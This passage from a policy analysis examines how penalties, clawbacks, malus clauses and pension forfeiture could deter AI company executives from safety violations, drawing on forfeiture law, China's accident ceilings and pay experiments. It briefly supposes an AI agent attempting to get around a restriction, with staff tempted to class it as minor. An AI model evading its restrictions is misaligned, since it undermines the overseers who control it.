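Taking back the profit wouldn't be enough either. If the board could recover her $20 million gain as well as the bonus, she would lose $28 million one time in five, an average of $5.6 million, and keep the profit the other four times. To deter her, the board would have to take $80 million on top of the profit.

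A $100 million penalty would cost her a fifth of her shares, and she is unlikely to sign a contract that allows it. Even ordinary employers rarely rely on large forfeits. They monitor workers instead, and in 1983 about 7% of private-sector workers in the United States, outside farming, were supervisors or inspectors. In the simplest model of Dickens and colleagues, a company would spend nothing on monitoring and would deter theft with enormous bonds, which employees forfeit if caught. Dickens and colleagues think the most plausible explanations for the difference are that the law restricts penalty clauses in employment contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. The legal restrictions might also stop a board from enforcing a $100 million clause, although a legislature could write an exception.

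### A five-year delay

So far we have assumed that the penalty comes at the same time as the gain. If the violation takes five years to come to light, and the executive discounts future money at 10% a year, a dollar lost then is worth 62 cents to her now (1 ÷ 1.1⁵). The penalty needed to deter her rises from $100 million to $161 million. The expected cost of losing an $8 million bonus falls from $1.6 million to just under $1 million, provided the company still holds the bonus. If the company deferred it for only four years, she has already received it, and the board has to try to claw it back.

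The threat of losing her pension still deters the official despite this delay, because her expected loss falls from $100,000 to about $62,000, which is more than the bribe. With a delay of eight years, her expected loss would fall below $47,000, and she would take the bribe.

A company can offset discounting by paying interest on deferred pay. If the $8 million grows by 10% a year, she stands to lose $12.9 million after five years, which is worth $8 million to her today. British banks and other employers consider the detection lag when they choose deferral periods, but the return on the deferred money matters too. A fixed cash sum deters less as the years pass, unless the employee is unusually patient.

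The delay also gives the executive time to sell her shares. If she sells at the higher price before the violation comes to light, the buyer bears the loss when the price falls. Under a rule that made her hold the shares for five years, she could lose the gain if the violation were discovered in that time. Such a rule would also put far more of her money at risk than deferring her bonus for longer.

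### Harm larger than the company is worth

An executive who keeps her shares already has a financial reason to avoid some disasters. If she held $500 million in shares and the price fell by a fifth when a violation came to light, she would lose about $100 million, enough to deter her without any pay penalty. The price could fall because of fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Trump's defence of the White House accord relies on losses of this kind.

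However, shareholders don't bear the harm that the company never pays for. Suppose the executive owns 1% of a company worth $50 billion. The early release adds $2 billion to its value but carries a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the gain. If the worst happens, courts can take everything the company has, and shareholders lose their $50 billion. On average, they still gain about $1.5 billion from the release. The executive's share is nearly $15 million, so she has a financial incentive to release early.

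Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the damages a court would award. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that frontier developers face this problem on a large scale. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone could use AI to spread a worse virus. Since a company can lose only what it has, it has no financial reason to guard against the portion of any damage greater than its assets.

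Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company couldn't, with the riskier ones paying more. This would leave more money for victims and give rivals a reason to watch each other. But it would do little to change the executive's incentives, because her company would still fail and she would still lose her $500 million, whoever paid the rest. The scheme could change her decision only if rivals learned of the release in time and had some way to stop it.

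Penalties can be smaller if they punish the dangerous act before any harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If detection is certain, charging $1 million for using the tank creates the same incentive as charging $10 million after a rupture, but a company with $2 million can pay only the smaller amount. Similarly, the AI company could pay $10 billion for the early release but not $1 trillion for the disaster. This is a good argument for penalising safety violations whether or not harm follows. However, setting the penalty requires an estimate of the chance of disaster, and for a new AI model experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred.

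To deter an executive, a personal penalty has to outweigh her gain, but it doesn't have to match the harm. An executive with $500 million could pay a $100 million fine. If detection is unlikely, however, the fine needed to deter her may exceed her wealth. If she stands to gain $20 million, even a fine that takes all $500 million can't deter her once her chance of paying it falls below 4%.

### What a personal penalty adds to a company fine

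In the simplest theory, it makes no difference whether the law fines the company or the executive. Polinsky and Shavell explain that the two can divide the cost by contract as they like. The company can agree to pay a fine imposed on the executive, and it can either absorb a fine imposed on itself or recover the money from her. Because what she finally pays depends on their contract, a personal fine needs a ban on indemnification and company-paid insurance to have much effect.

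The result also depends on both parties being able to pay. If the law fines only an employee and the fine exceeds her savings, neither she nor the company pays the excess, so the state does better to fine the company. But a company that can pay the whole fine may still be unable to control its staff adequately, because it can dismiss an employee or cut her pay but can't imprison her. Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1993 that prison may then be useful, because the employee has too little money for any contract to deter her. Their example is a firm that can't stop its staff from rigging bids.

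This reasoning fits a salaried safety manager better than a billionaire founder. The theory treats the company as an employer that wants to control its staff, but a founder who controls the board is in effect her own employer. Personal penalties matter in her case because she won't claw back her own pay after the company pays a fine. If she owns 1% of the shares, the company's fine would have to reach $10 billion to cost her $100 million, whereas a regulator could fine her that amount directly. A personal penalty can also reach an executive who has resigned and sold her shares, while a company fine would fall on the people who bought them.

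A personal fine adds much less deterrence when a catastrophe causes the company to fail, because a founder whose fortune was in its stock then has little left for a regulator to take. Personal fines are therefore most useful for violations that the company survives, including those discovered before anyone is hurt.

### The costs of a large penalty

Regulators make mistakes, and larger penalties make those mistakes more expensive. Suppose investigators examine one release in five, wrongly clear 20% of the guilty executives they investigate and wrongly penalise 10% of the innocent ones. Breaking the rules then raises an executive's chance of paying from 2% to 16%. With a difference of 14 percentage points, the penalty has to rise from $100 million to about $143 million to deter the $20 million violation. At that penalty, an executive who follows every rule faces an expected loss of about $2.9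 million.

She can reduce that risk by taking more precautions than the danger justifies, which Polinsky and Shavell describe as a common response to legal error. In an industry where one mistake might cost a trillion dollars, some excess caution is worthwhile. But it does damage if she spends the time on paperwork that would impress a court instead of on making the model safer. She may also ask for more pay. Dickens and colleagues note that workers need higher wages if they might lose a large bond unfairly. An extra $2.9 million is small for a company worth $50 billion, though a start-up could struggle to pay it.

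People also shift their effort to whatever the inspector checks. In Olken's study, the auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but not who was hired, and officials in the audited villages gave more of the paid work to their relatives. If an AI company's board ties a penalty to a fixed list of tests, executives will have a reason to move staff onto those tests and away from dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

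A very large penalty for a small violation can encourage a bigger one. If skipping one test costs an executive her whole fortune, the penalty gives her no further reason to run the others. Polinsky and Shavell propose making penalties rise with the harm. That means keeping the penalty for a late incident report well below the penalty for a dangerous release, even though a small penalty will fail to deter some late reports.

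Finally, the executive can lower p herself. Heyes (1994) argues that companies affect how easy they are to inspect, and he reports extensive anecdotal evidence of firms making their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. An executive who might lose $100 million has much more reason to do this than one who might lose $8 million. If keeping warnings out of writing cuts her chance of paying from 20% to 10%, the expected penalty drops to $10 million and the early release becomes profitable again. Doubling the penalty to $200 million would bring the expected penalty back to $20 million but also give her twice as much reason to hide the evidence.

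## Pension forfeiture for public employees, and why its effect does not carry over to companies

A public pension comes close to the bond that Becker and Stigler described. A government holds back part of an employee's pay for decades, the sum grows with each year of service, and in most American states the government can legally keep some or all of it after certain crimes. The evidence that the threat of losing this money prevents misconduct is weak, even though public pensions are where such a threat should be most likely to work. Several things that make the threat serious for a police officer are also missing for a chief executive.

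### The Hiss Act

In 1950 a jury convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury in a case about secrets passed to a communist agent. Congress responded in 1954 with a law now known as the Hiss Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loss of Federal Pensions for Members of Congress Convicted of Certain Offenses*, the original version took the pension of any federal employee convicted of disloyalty, bribery, a conflict of interest or an abuse of office. Stein (2014), in *Pension Forfeiture and Prosecutorial Policy-Making*, cites a 1972 ruling that Congress could not punish Hiss himself under the law because it was passed after his offence.

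By 1961 Congress thought the law went too far. Some former employees and their families had lost retirement income over fairly minor offences, on top of the employee's fine or prison sentence. Congress therefore passed *Public Law 87-299* (1961), which limited forfeiture to national security cases such as treason, espionage and sabotage. A federal official imprisoned for taking bribes could then keep her pension. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and Federal Pensions* calls the change an "overcorrection" and argues that some officials who commit bribery or extortion should again lose at least part of their pensions.

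For crimes still on the list, forfeiture is automatic. The Attorney General certifies the conviction, and the agency that runs the pension must stop paying it. Resigning first doesn't help, but a presidential pardon does. The former employee gets back their own contributions with interest. Their spouse receives a spouse's pension only after cooperating fully with the investigation. *Pension Forfeiture* (Jacobs, Friel and O'Callaghan, 1997) describes this condition as a large financial incentive to inform on one's partner.

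In 2007 Congress again made corruption grounds for forfeiting a pension, but only for its own members, and in 2012 it added more offences. A member convicted of one of these offences loses the pension earned in Congress but keeps any pension from military or other federal service. The crime must relate directly to the member's official duties.

### State laws today

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, counts 30 states that can take a public employee's pension after misconduct. Three of them allow only garnishment, in which the government takes only enough to cover a debt such as restitution. In 15 of the 30, only financial crimes such as theft and bribery count, so an officer convicted of beating a prisoner would normally keep her pension. Randazzo and Shaw's *Which States Have Laws that Allow for Police Pension Forfeiture?* finds 23 states whose laws cover police officers.

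The laws also differ in who makes the decision and how much the employee loses.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss Act (federal employees) | Conviction for a listed national-security crime | Nobody; forfeiture is automatic | The government-funded pension |
| 2007 and 2012 laws (members of Congress) | Conviction for a listed corruption crime | The federal personnel office, which can spare the family | The pension earned in Congress |
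| Florida | Conviction for a felony that breaches public trust | The pension board, after a hearing | The pension, but not her own contributions |
| Illinois | Conviction for any job-related felony | The pension board, which has no discretion | The pension, but not her own contributions |
| New York | Conviction for a felony related to public office | A judge, in a separate case | Part or all of the pension |
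| New Jersey | "Dishonorable" service, with or without a conviction | The pension board, except for listed crimes | Part or all of the pension |

New Jersey's law has the broadest trigger. Its pension boards weigh eleven factors, including the employee's motives, the gravity of the misconduct and its connection with the job. They face no time limit and can reopen a pension years after retirement if new facts emerge, according to the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026). A retired officer therefore has money at risk for the rest of her life, whereas a British banker's bonus can be fully paid out after four years.

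Many states can't apply a new forfeiture law to people already in the pension system, because their courts treat the pension as part of the employment contract. Stein explains that New York's 2011 law covered only officials who joined the system after the law took effect. Jacobs and colleagues imagine a senior employee who recruits a junior one into a crime. The senior employee is more to blame but keeps his pension because he was hired earlier. A company that added a safety clause only to new share awards would create a similar gap between its founders and its recent hires.

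### Whether the threat reduces misconduct

Johnsen and Marcus asked whether stricter forfeiture could save governments money by reducing pension costs or the damages cities pay for police misconduct. They compared forfeiture rules across states and found lower rates of police misconduct in states with stronger laws. They call this evidence "initial and admittedly casual".

States with strict forfeiture laws may have less police misconduct for other reasons. They may also train their officers better or dismiss bad ones sooner. Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, argues that union contracts and civil-service rules limit a city's ability to discipline its police. If those limits are weaker in states with strict forfeiture laws, that could explain the difference in misconduct. A strict law also gives officers and their friends more reason to hide misconduct, which would lower the recorded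 rate without reducing misconduct itself.

Johnsen and Marcus also say it is uncontroversial that misconduct falls as the expected loss from it rises. This prediction comes from theory and depends on officers believing they could lose their pensions. Reason Foundation, which is sympathetic to forfeiture, describes the evidence that it works as largely anecdotal.

New York's 2011 law makes a better test possible. Officials who joined before and after the cut-off date worked in the same offices, under the same managers and investigators, but only the later group could lose their pensions. A researcher could compare the two groups' misconduct, adjusting for age and seniority. Nevada's law, which covers employees hired after 2015, would allow a similar comparison. Convictions are rare, so either study would probably need to count complaints or disciplinary findings instead.

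New Jersey's experience suggests that the chance of losing a pension can be small even when misconduct is on record. The Office of the State Comptroller searched news articles and disciplinary reports and found almost 60 police pensioners with records of misconduct. The pension board had never reviewed 21 of them, because nobody had told it about their misconduct. One had retired while facing charges related to child pornography and was later convicted. By January 2026, the board had reviewed almost all of the 21 and imposed partial forfeiture on three.

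These figures don't show how often misconduct in general leads to forfeiture, because the investigators looked for people who were still drawing a pension and would have missed anyone who had already lost one. But most of the 21 lost nothing even after a state watchdog had given the board the evidence.

### The critique by Jacobs, Friel and O'Callaghan

Courts and legislators have mostly assumed that forfeiture deters misconduct. Otto Kerner, a former governor of Illinois, lost his state pension after a conviction for crimes committed in office, and the Illinois Supreme Court said the law was meant to discourage official wrongdoing. Jacobs and colleagues reply that "every punishment could be justified on exactly the same grounds". This is a fair complaint about the court's reasoning, but they also have no data on whether forfeiture deters.

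Their argument about the size of the penalty is stronger. A building inspector who takes one $100 bribe after 25 years of honest work can lose a pension worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a judge who sells verdicts in his second year has hardly any pension to lose. In Becker's theory, the penalty should depend on the offender's gain and the chance of being caught, but the size of a pension depends on neither.

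Jacobs and colleagues prefer prison and criminal fines to pension forfeiture. A court can set a fine to fit the offence, and the pension fund can pay it out of the offender's benefits. They also point out that forfeiture hurts innocent spouses and children, and that it makes public jobs less attractive, since many people accept lower government wages for a secure pension.

The paper recommends New Jersey's approach if states insist on forfeiture. That approach comes from the case of Uricoli, a police officer who fixed a single traffic ticket, for no payment, after more than 23 years of service. The pension board refused him any pension, but the state's supreme court let him keep what he had earned before the offence.

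That result seems fair, but the method behind it removes most of the deterrent late in a career. In the earlier example, the threat of losing a whole $1 million pension deterred an official from taking a $50,000 bribe. Suppose she earns that pension evenly over 25 years, at $40,000 a year, and is offered the bribe after 23. If she can lose only the pension rights she earns after the bribe, she risks $80,000. With the same 10% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $8,000, so she accepts. New Jersey's boards start with this method but can choose a harsher one when the result is unreasonable.

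### China's ceilings on accidental deaths

Pension forfeiture punishes corruption and abuse much more often than carelessness about safety. China has used a career penalty for safety failures, which the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). From 2004, the central government gave each province yearly ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling risked losing their chance of promotion.

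Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so if officials in a province try to stay near a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, the total should sometimes be 995 and sometimes 1,005. Across many provinces and years, totals slightly above the ceiling should be nearly as common as totals slightly below it. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp drop at the ceiling, with many reports just below it and far fewer just above.

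Some of this could be real, since officials who are near the limit in November might shut dangerous mines for the rest of the year. But nobody can control accidents precisely enough to produce a sudden break at one number, so Fisman and Wang interpret the break as a sign of manipulation. For instance, an official could delay reporting a death until January or record it under another category.

Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also put the careers of city officials at risk. City officials are closer to the mines and roads where people die, so they may have prevented more deaths, but they could also more easily underreport them. Without an independent count, such as one from hospitals, it is hard to tell how much of the additional fall was real.

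An AI company that tied bonuses to a count of serious incidents would face a worse version of this problem. Deaths are clear events, but engineers can honestly disagree about whether an AI agent's attempt to get around a restriction was serious. If the chief executive loses her bonus at the sixth serious incident, her staff will find reasons to classify it as minor. A ceiling also works only for events that happen often. A company may take large risks for years and still have a count of zero catastrophes.

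### Taking a pension from a private employee

An American company can't copy the public forfeiture laws for its ordinary staff because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) protects vested pensions in private companies, even when the worker has stolen from the employer. Curtis Guidry, a union official, pleaded guilty to embezzling more than $377,000 from his union, which then tried to collect a $275,000 judgment from his pension. In *Guidry v. Sheet Metal Workers National Pension Fund* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to allow it. The court held that Congress had chosen to protect pensioners and their families even if victims went unpaid, and that only Congress could make exceptions.

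Before ERISA, company pension plans often contained "bad boy" clauses, which cancelled the pension of a worker who harmed the business. Congress thought this gave employers too much power, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The same concern arises in theory with bonds, because an employer who can keep the money has a reason to find fault with the worker.

In 1996, Congress made an exception that lets the government collect criminal fines and restitution from protected pensions, Stein reports. A sentencing court can therefore take money from a private pension even though the employer can't.

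ERISA protects senior executives much less than it protects their staff. It exempts top-hat plans, which are unfunded plans that a company keeps mainly for its managers and highest-paid employees. The exemption includes the vesting rules, so a top-hat plan can contain a bad-boy clause. Tax law also caps the pension from a protected plan at about $290,000 a year in 2026. If a company promises its chief executive a pension of $2 million a year, at least 85% of it has to come from somewhere else, usually a top-hat plan.

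So a contract can remove this difference for executives without a change in the law. A top-hat pension would also have an advantage over a deferred bonus, because it pays out throughout retirement and a safety violation discovered ten years later could still cost the executive money. The board would have to write the forfeiture clause before she earned the pension, or persuade her to accept it afterwards.

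Frontier developers are mostly young companies, though, and young technology companies seldom offer traditional pensions. They pay staff in shares and contribute to individual retirement accounts, which belong to the employee once vested. Johnsen and Marcus suggest that governments might move to such accounts if forfeiture does not work. An AI company that wanted a pension-like penalty would have to create a pension or, more simply, make executives wait until retirement for some of their shares.

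### Convictions and judgement calls

Most forfeiture laws require a conviction or a guilty plea. This protects employees from a vindictive boss, and the pension board doesn't have to decide whether a crime took place. Reason Foundation says this standard is so high that states seldom use the laws outside cases that make headlines.

A defendant can also avoid forfeiture by pleading guilty to a crime that isn't on the list. Corrine Brown, a former Florida congresswoman, won an appeal against her conviction on 18 counts, including fraud. Before her retrial she pleaded guilty to a single unlisted tax offence, and so kept a pension of about $71,000 a year. Prosecutors charged Duncan Hunter of California with 60 counts and accepted a guilty plea to one, which was also unlisted. *Fifteen Years after Reform Laws, No Congressional Felons Have Lost Their Taxpayer-funded Pension* (2022), from the National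 Taxpayers Union Foundation, describes both cases. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes, could not confirm that any member of Congress had lost a pension under the 2007 law.

The threat of forfeiture may still have helped prosecutors in these cases by giving defendants a reason to plead guilty. But it deters an official less if she expects to keep her pension through a plea deal.

Congress has tried to close the gaps with the *No CORRUPTION Act*, which became law in 2024 and stops a member's pension on conviction instead of after the last appeal. Even so, former senator Bob Menendez was probably still eligible for his pension after a corruption conviction (Fox, 2025, *Federal law now strips convicts like Bob Menendez of congressional pensions*). A 2026 House bill would add more corruption crimes to the offences that trigger forfeiture, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Congress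 Moves to Halt Pensions for Congressional Convicts*.

A penalty that requires a criminal conviction would miss most safety violations at AI companies, because breaking a company's own rules is often not a crime. An executive who releases a model before her team has finished testing it may even have a reasonable argument that the remaining tests didn't matter.

New Jersey allows forfeiture without a conviction. In 1992 its supreme court upheld the loss of a police chief's whole pension, although he had no felony conviction. He had punished an officer by assigning him to foot patrol every day for two and a half years. More recently, the pension board often treated retirement in "good standing" as a reason for little or no forfeiture. One officer who benefited had repeatedly punched a handcuffed man, according to the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller. The board had the same eleven factors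 to consider in each case, but no instructions on how to weigh them.

A contract could do better by naming specific acts, such as releasing a model before completing the tests in the company's safety framework, missing a legal deadline for reporting an incident or disobeying a regulator's order. An arbitrator could establish most of these from documents. Such a contract still wouldn't cover an executive who completed every test but misjudged the results, because more detailed terms can't turn a judgement call into a clear violation.

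### Who decides, and what they know

In the public sector, the people who decide on forfeiture usually work for a pension board or a court, and they gained nothing from the misconduct. A company's directors may have approved the launch that broke the safety rules, and they often own shares that rose because of it. They also have a legal reason to hesitate, because taking back a chief executive's pay for a safety violation comes close to admitting that one occurred, and anyone suing the company will quote the decision in court. The company would recover perhaps $8 million, a negligible amount for a business worth $50 billion.

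Independence alone doesn't solve the problem. New Jersey's police and fire pension board had a strong financial reason to be strict, since its fund was more than $4.4 billion short of what it owed. But seven of its twelve seats belong to serving or retired police officers and firefighters, who may sympathise with a colleague. The larger failure came earlier, in the police departments that employed the officers. Many of the local staff responsible for reporting misconduct didn't understand their role. Some departments signed settlements that deliberately kept information from the board, because an officer with a secure pension would leave quietly and the pension fund would bear the cost.

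Company boards face the same temptation. To get a chief executive to leave without a fight, a board can sign a severance agreement that waives the company's claims against her, including its right to claw back her pay. It may do so before anyone outside the company knows about the violation.

A statute could remove much of this difference. It could give the decision to a judge, as New York does with pensions, or to a safety regulator. It could also require the company to report violations to that judge or regulator, and bar enforcement of any severance term that waives a safety clawback. A contract could name an outside arbitrator, but the company would still have to bring the case.

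### Insurance and replacement pay

When a state takes away an official's pension, she normally has no employer left to make up the loss, whereas an executive who keeps her job may have both an employer and an insurer willing to cover it.

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a company pay an executive's legal costs, settlements and fines if she acted in good faith. The company can also buy her insurance against losses that it can't cover itself. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, is the best-known evidence on how well this protection works. It found only 13 cases in the 25 years from 1980 in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

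Directors rarely pay with their own money, mainly because both sides in a shareholder lawsuit have good reason to settle for an amount the insurance will pay. Shareholders want money quickly, and the insurer has it. Directors want to settle before a court finds that they acted dishonestly, because such a finding could cancel their insurance. The exceptions tend to involve a bankrupt company, too little insurance and directors rich enough to be worth pursuing. Enron's outside directors paid $13 million of their own money after the company collapsed, and WorldCom's paid about $25 million.

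Outside directors don't run the company, so these numbers understate the risk to a chief executive. She is more likely to have known about the wrongdoing, and regulators are more likely to pursue her. Still, an ordinary negligence claim over an AI safety failure would probably end the same way, with the insurer paying. An executive would be most exposed after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

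Replacement pay is harder to prevent than insurance. Suppose a board cancels $8 million of an executive's unvested shares, then raises her annual award by $2 million for each of the next four years. If she stays, she recovers the full amount. The directors can say they needed to keep her, and this may be true. A convicted official usually cannot recover her pension this way, because she has lost her job too.

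A statute can prohibit indemnification and company-paid insurance for a safety penalty, as Rule 10D-1 does for pay recovered after a restatement. It could also limit an executive's total pay for several years after a violation, which would be easier to enforce than a rule that depends on the board's motives. With that limit, however, the company might lose an executive it needs to a competitor. A contract could include both restrictions, but the board could later agree to waive them.

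### A pension's share of a person's wealth

Jacobs and colleagues write that many public employees depend on their pensions because they have saved little else for old age. William Brennan, a New York judge, took about $50,000 in bribes to fix four criminal cases. No New York forfeiture law applied to him, so he kept his pension of $41,236 a year, or about $825,000 over twenty years. If he had risked losing it, his expected pension loss would have exceeded the bribes at any chance of forfeiture above about 6%, even without counting his 26-month prison sentence. His situation is close to that of the official with the $1 million pension in the theoretical example.

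Forfeiture deters officials much less when their corruption is on a larger scale. John Cassiliano, a manager in New York City's sanitation department, admitted taking more than $660,000 in bribes. A pension the size of Brennan's would have deterred him only if he thought he had at least an 80% chance of losing it.

The threat of losing a pension may also fail to deter a rich official. Chris Collins, a wealthy businessman who represented part of New York in Congress, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit securities fraud. Prosecutors said that his tip about a failed drug trial had saved his son and others more than $768,000. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation believes that his crimes should have cost him his congressional pension, but that a presidential pardon protected it. It is doubtful that the forfeiture law covered his crimes, because trading on a drug company's secrets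 was not part of his official duties. Even if the law had clearly applied, he would have risked losing only $10,555 a year, or about $211,000 over twenty years.

Collins was a public employee with a public pension, but forfeiture would have deterred him about as little as it would a rich founder. The size of the loss relative to a person's wealth and gain matters more than who employs them. A head of safety with modest savings and most of her future income in unvested shares is closer to Brennan, and a malus clause might well deter her.

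Malus cannot take a founder's existing shares, but the government can use them to collect a criminal fine. The 1996 law lets it collect from "all property" of the offender, and federal courts can set the fine as high as twice her gain or twice her victims' loss. If nobody has yet suffered a loss, the limit is normally twice her gain. By Becker's formula, such a fine deters her only if she has more than a 50% chance of paying it. The executive who would gain $20 million from an early release could owe at most $40 million, when $100 million is needed to deter her. A legislature that expected to punish one violation in five would have to allow fines of more than five times the gain.

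## Experiments on deferred pay and clawback

Comparisons between states can't show whether strict pension-forfeiture laws reduce police misconduct, because the states also differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to different pay schemes, so if those who could lose their bonuses act more cautiously, the scheme is the likely cause. In one experiment, volunteers took fewer risks under malus, but the effect faded once their bonus depended on a high target. In another, financial executives became less willing to correct a mistake when the correction would cost them more.

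### Malus and bonus caps in the laboratory

From 2014 to 2023 Britain capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by three Bank of England staff and a researcher at the London School of Economics, who tested whether a cap or malus would make people more careful with a bank's money. Each of 173 volunteers, recruited through a university, played an investment manager at an imaginary bank and chose one of six assets. The bonus was real but small, at £1 for every £1 million the asset earned.

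The researchers split the volunteers at random into three groups. One group received the whole bonus whenever the asset made money. Another could earn no more than £4 per choice. The third faced malus, meaning it lost the bonus if the asset failed in the following year, which the researchers simulated immediately.

The chance of failure was the same in both years, so under malus an asset paid out only if it succeeded in both. The table shows the average bonus from two of the assets and from a riskier hypothetical one added here for illustration.

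| Asset | Full bonus | Bonus capped at £4 | Malus | Malus, with a £5 million target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £1 million, 5% chance of failure | £0.95 | £0.95 | £0.90 | £0 |
| Earns £2 million, 15% chance of failure | £1.70 | £1.70 | £1.45 | £0 |
| Earns £6 million, 60% chance of failure (invented) | £2.40 | £1.60 | £0.96 | £0.96 |

Someone who cared only about the average bonus would choose the riskiest asset under the full bonus and the middle one under the cap or malus. The volunteers' choices shifted in the same direction. Those on the full bonus took more risk than they had when investing an imaginary inheritance of their own, and those with a cap or malus chose high-risk assets less often than the full-bonus group did.

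The cap also seemed to discourage effort, while malus didn't. In a separate task, volunteers could uncover more assets by doing long sums by hand. About 19% of the capped group didn't attempt a single sum, compared with 9% of the full-bonus group and 7% of the malus group. The difference between the capped and full-bonus groups is about six people, so this is weak evidence. But the result makes sense, because a cap limits what someone can earn by finding a better investment, while malus leaves that reward in place and makes it conditional on the investment lasting.

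### Bonuses that depend on a target or a rival

In a later task the volunteers received a bonus only if their asset beat a high target. All three groups took much more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. This is because a cautious choice can't reach the target and pays nothing, as the last column of the table shows, so malus has no bonus to cancel. The only way to earn anything is to take a risk and succeed twice.

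Harris, Tanaka and Soane found similar results in a follow-up with 253 participants, who in some rounds earned a bonus only if they outperformed their peers. Competition increased risk-taking and significantly weakened the effect of both the cap and malus. But participants took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

An AI company can easily create this kind of competition by accident. Suppose a chief executive receives $6 million in shares only if her company releases a more capable model than its main rival by December. If the safety tests would take until February, waiting costs her the whole award. A malus clause gives her little reason to wait, because the shares it could take away are ones she would not receive if she waited. The board would also have to change the target.

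Companies have a reason to keep such targets, though. *Performance thresholds, effort and risk-taking* (Campos-Mercade, Currarini and colleagues, 2026) predicts from theory that thresholds usually make people work harder. A board could keep the release target and add a condition like the one in the Bank's follow-up, so that no senior executive is paid the award if anyone in the company commits a serious safety violation. This would give executives a reason to watch each other, but also a reason to keep violations quiet, as Chinese officials near their accident ceilings seem to have done.

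Incentives like these can influence people who aren't unusually callous. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson and Holm offered a large and varied sample of people bonuses and competitive pay for taking risks on behalf of others. The participants responded "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", although those with stronger social concerns responded less. A company could try to hire people with such concerns, but it would be unwise to assume that its executives will ignore a $6 million award because strangers bear the risk.

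Laboratory experiments also leave out the employer's response. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023) point out in *Does the bonus cap work?* that the cap in the follow-up limited total pay, whereas the real rule limited only the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, so a bank could raise salaries and leave total pay unchanged. They also describe a theoretical model in which a bank gets round a clawback rule by making bonuses rise faster than profits. A board that wants fast releases can likewise offset a malus rule by rewriting the rest of an executive's contract.

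### Resistance to admitting an error

In the Bank's experiments a computer decided whether an asset had failed, but in a company people decide whether something has gone wrong, and some of them may lose money if they decide it has. Companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks later restated their accounts less often. This could mean that their executives made fewer errors or admitted fewer. Pyzoha (2015), in *Why do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?*, tested the second explanation on chief financial officers, controllers and treasurers.

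Pyzoha's dissertation, *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization on Financial Reporting* (2013), contains the fullest account of the experiment. He asked each executive to imagine being the finance chief of a medical equipment company whose auditors have concluded that last year's accounts overstated the value of some of its assets. The error came from a manager at a subsidiary. It is small, but correcting it would push earnings below stock analysts' forecasts and trigger a clawback of the finance chief's incentive pay.

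Every participant had earned $2.5 million that year. Half would have to return $1 million of it and the other half $2 million. Pyzoha also varied the auditors' experience in the company's industry. The executives then rated how likely they were to accept the correction, from 0% to 100%.

| Auditors | $1 million at stake | $2 million at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Not specialists in the industry | 45% | 20% |
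| Specialists in the industry | 40% | 35% |

With non-specialist auditors, doubling the money at stake cut the average likelihood of acceptance by more than half. With specialists, the difference was not statistically significant. The accounting standard didn't prescribe one method for valuing the assets, and about half of the executives defended their position by saying that the choice was subjective, although they had read that the auditors' method might be sounder.

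Pyzoha explains the resistance by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People who face a certain loss will often take a bigger risk for a chance to avoid it. Accepting the correction means losing the money for sure, so an executive may dispute it for a chance to keep everything. Specialist auditors probably helped because their judgement is harder for an executive to dismiss. However, participants in every group were very unlikely to recommend replacing the auditors, and on average they put the chance of their asking the audit firm's national office for its view at 73%.

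The experiment has some serious weaknesses. All the participants were subject to a clawback, so Pyzoha could compare a large clawback with a smaller one, but not with none. Of the 112 executives who finished, his dissertation analysed only the 60 who correctly recalled the details of the case, and most of those he dropped had misremembered their pay. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The finding about specialist auditors would only just have passed the usual statistical test if he had allowed for an effect in either direction. According to Posner's (2015) summary of the published article, executives with more incentive pay were about 40% less likely to accept a non-specialist's correction, compared with 55% in the dissertation.

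Even so, the result matters for AI companies because people can more easily dispute whether a safety violation occurred than what a machine is worth. If a company's rules forbid releasing a model with "dangerous" hacking abilities, somebody has to decide whether a worrying test result meets that description. A head of safety who would lose most of her savings over a violation has a strong reason to call the test flawed. A founder with $2 billion in shares would hardly notice losing an $8 million bonus, so the clawback gives her much less reason to dispute the result, though she may still do so to protect the share price. The employees whom a pay penalty deters most therefore also have the most reason to hide a violation after it happens.

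One remedy is to take the decision away from the people whose pay depends on it. Accounting Today's *Study suggests clawbacks on exec comp won't work* reports that Pyzoha suggested limiting executives' influence over restatements, perhaps through a law giving a role to the financial expert on the board's audit committee. An AI company could let outside experts classify its incidents. It could also reduce the incentive to hide violations by promising to take less from an executive who reports one promptly than from one who conceals it.

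### Losing pay compared with missing a bonus

A company can often describe the same pay as either $10 with a $5 bonus for success or $15 with a $5 deduction for failure. People tend to work harder to avoid the deduction than to earn the bonus. Bulte, List and Van Soest (2019) tested this on about 1,000 workers in Uganda and found higher output when the contract described the incentive as a loss.

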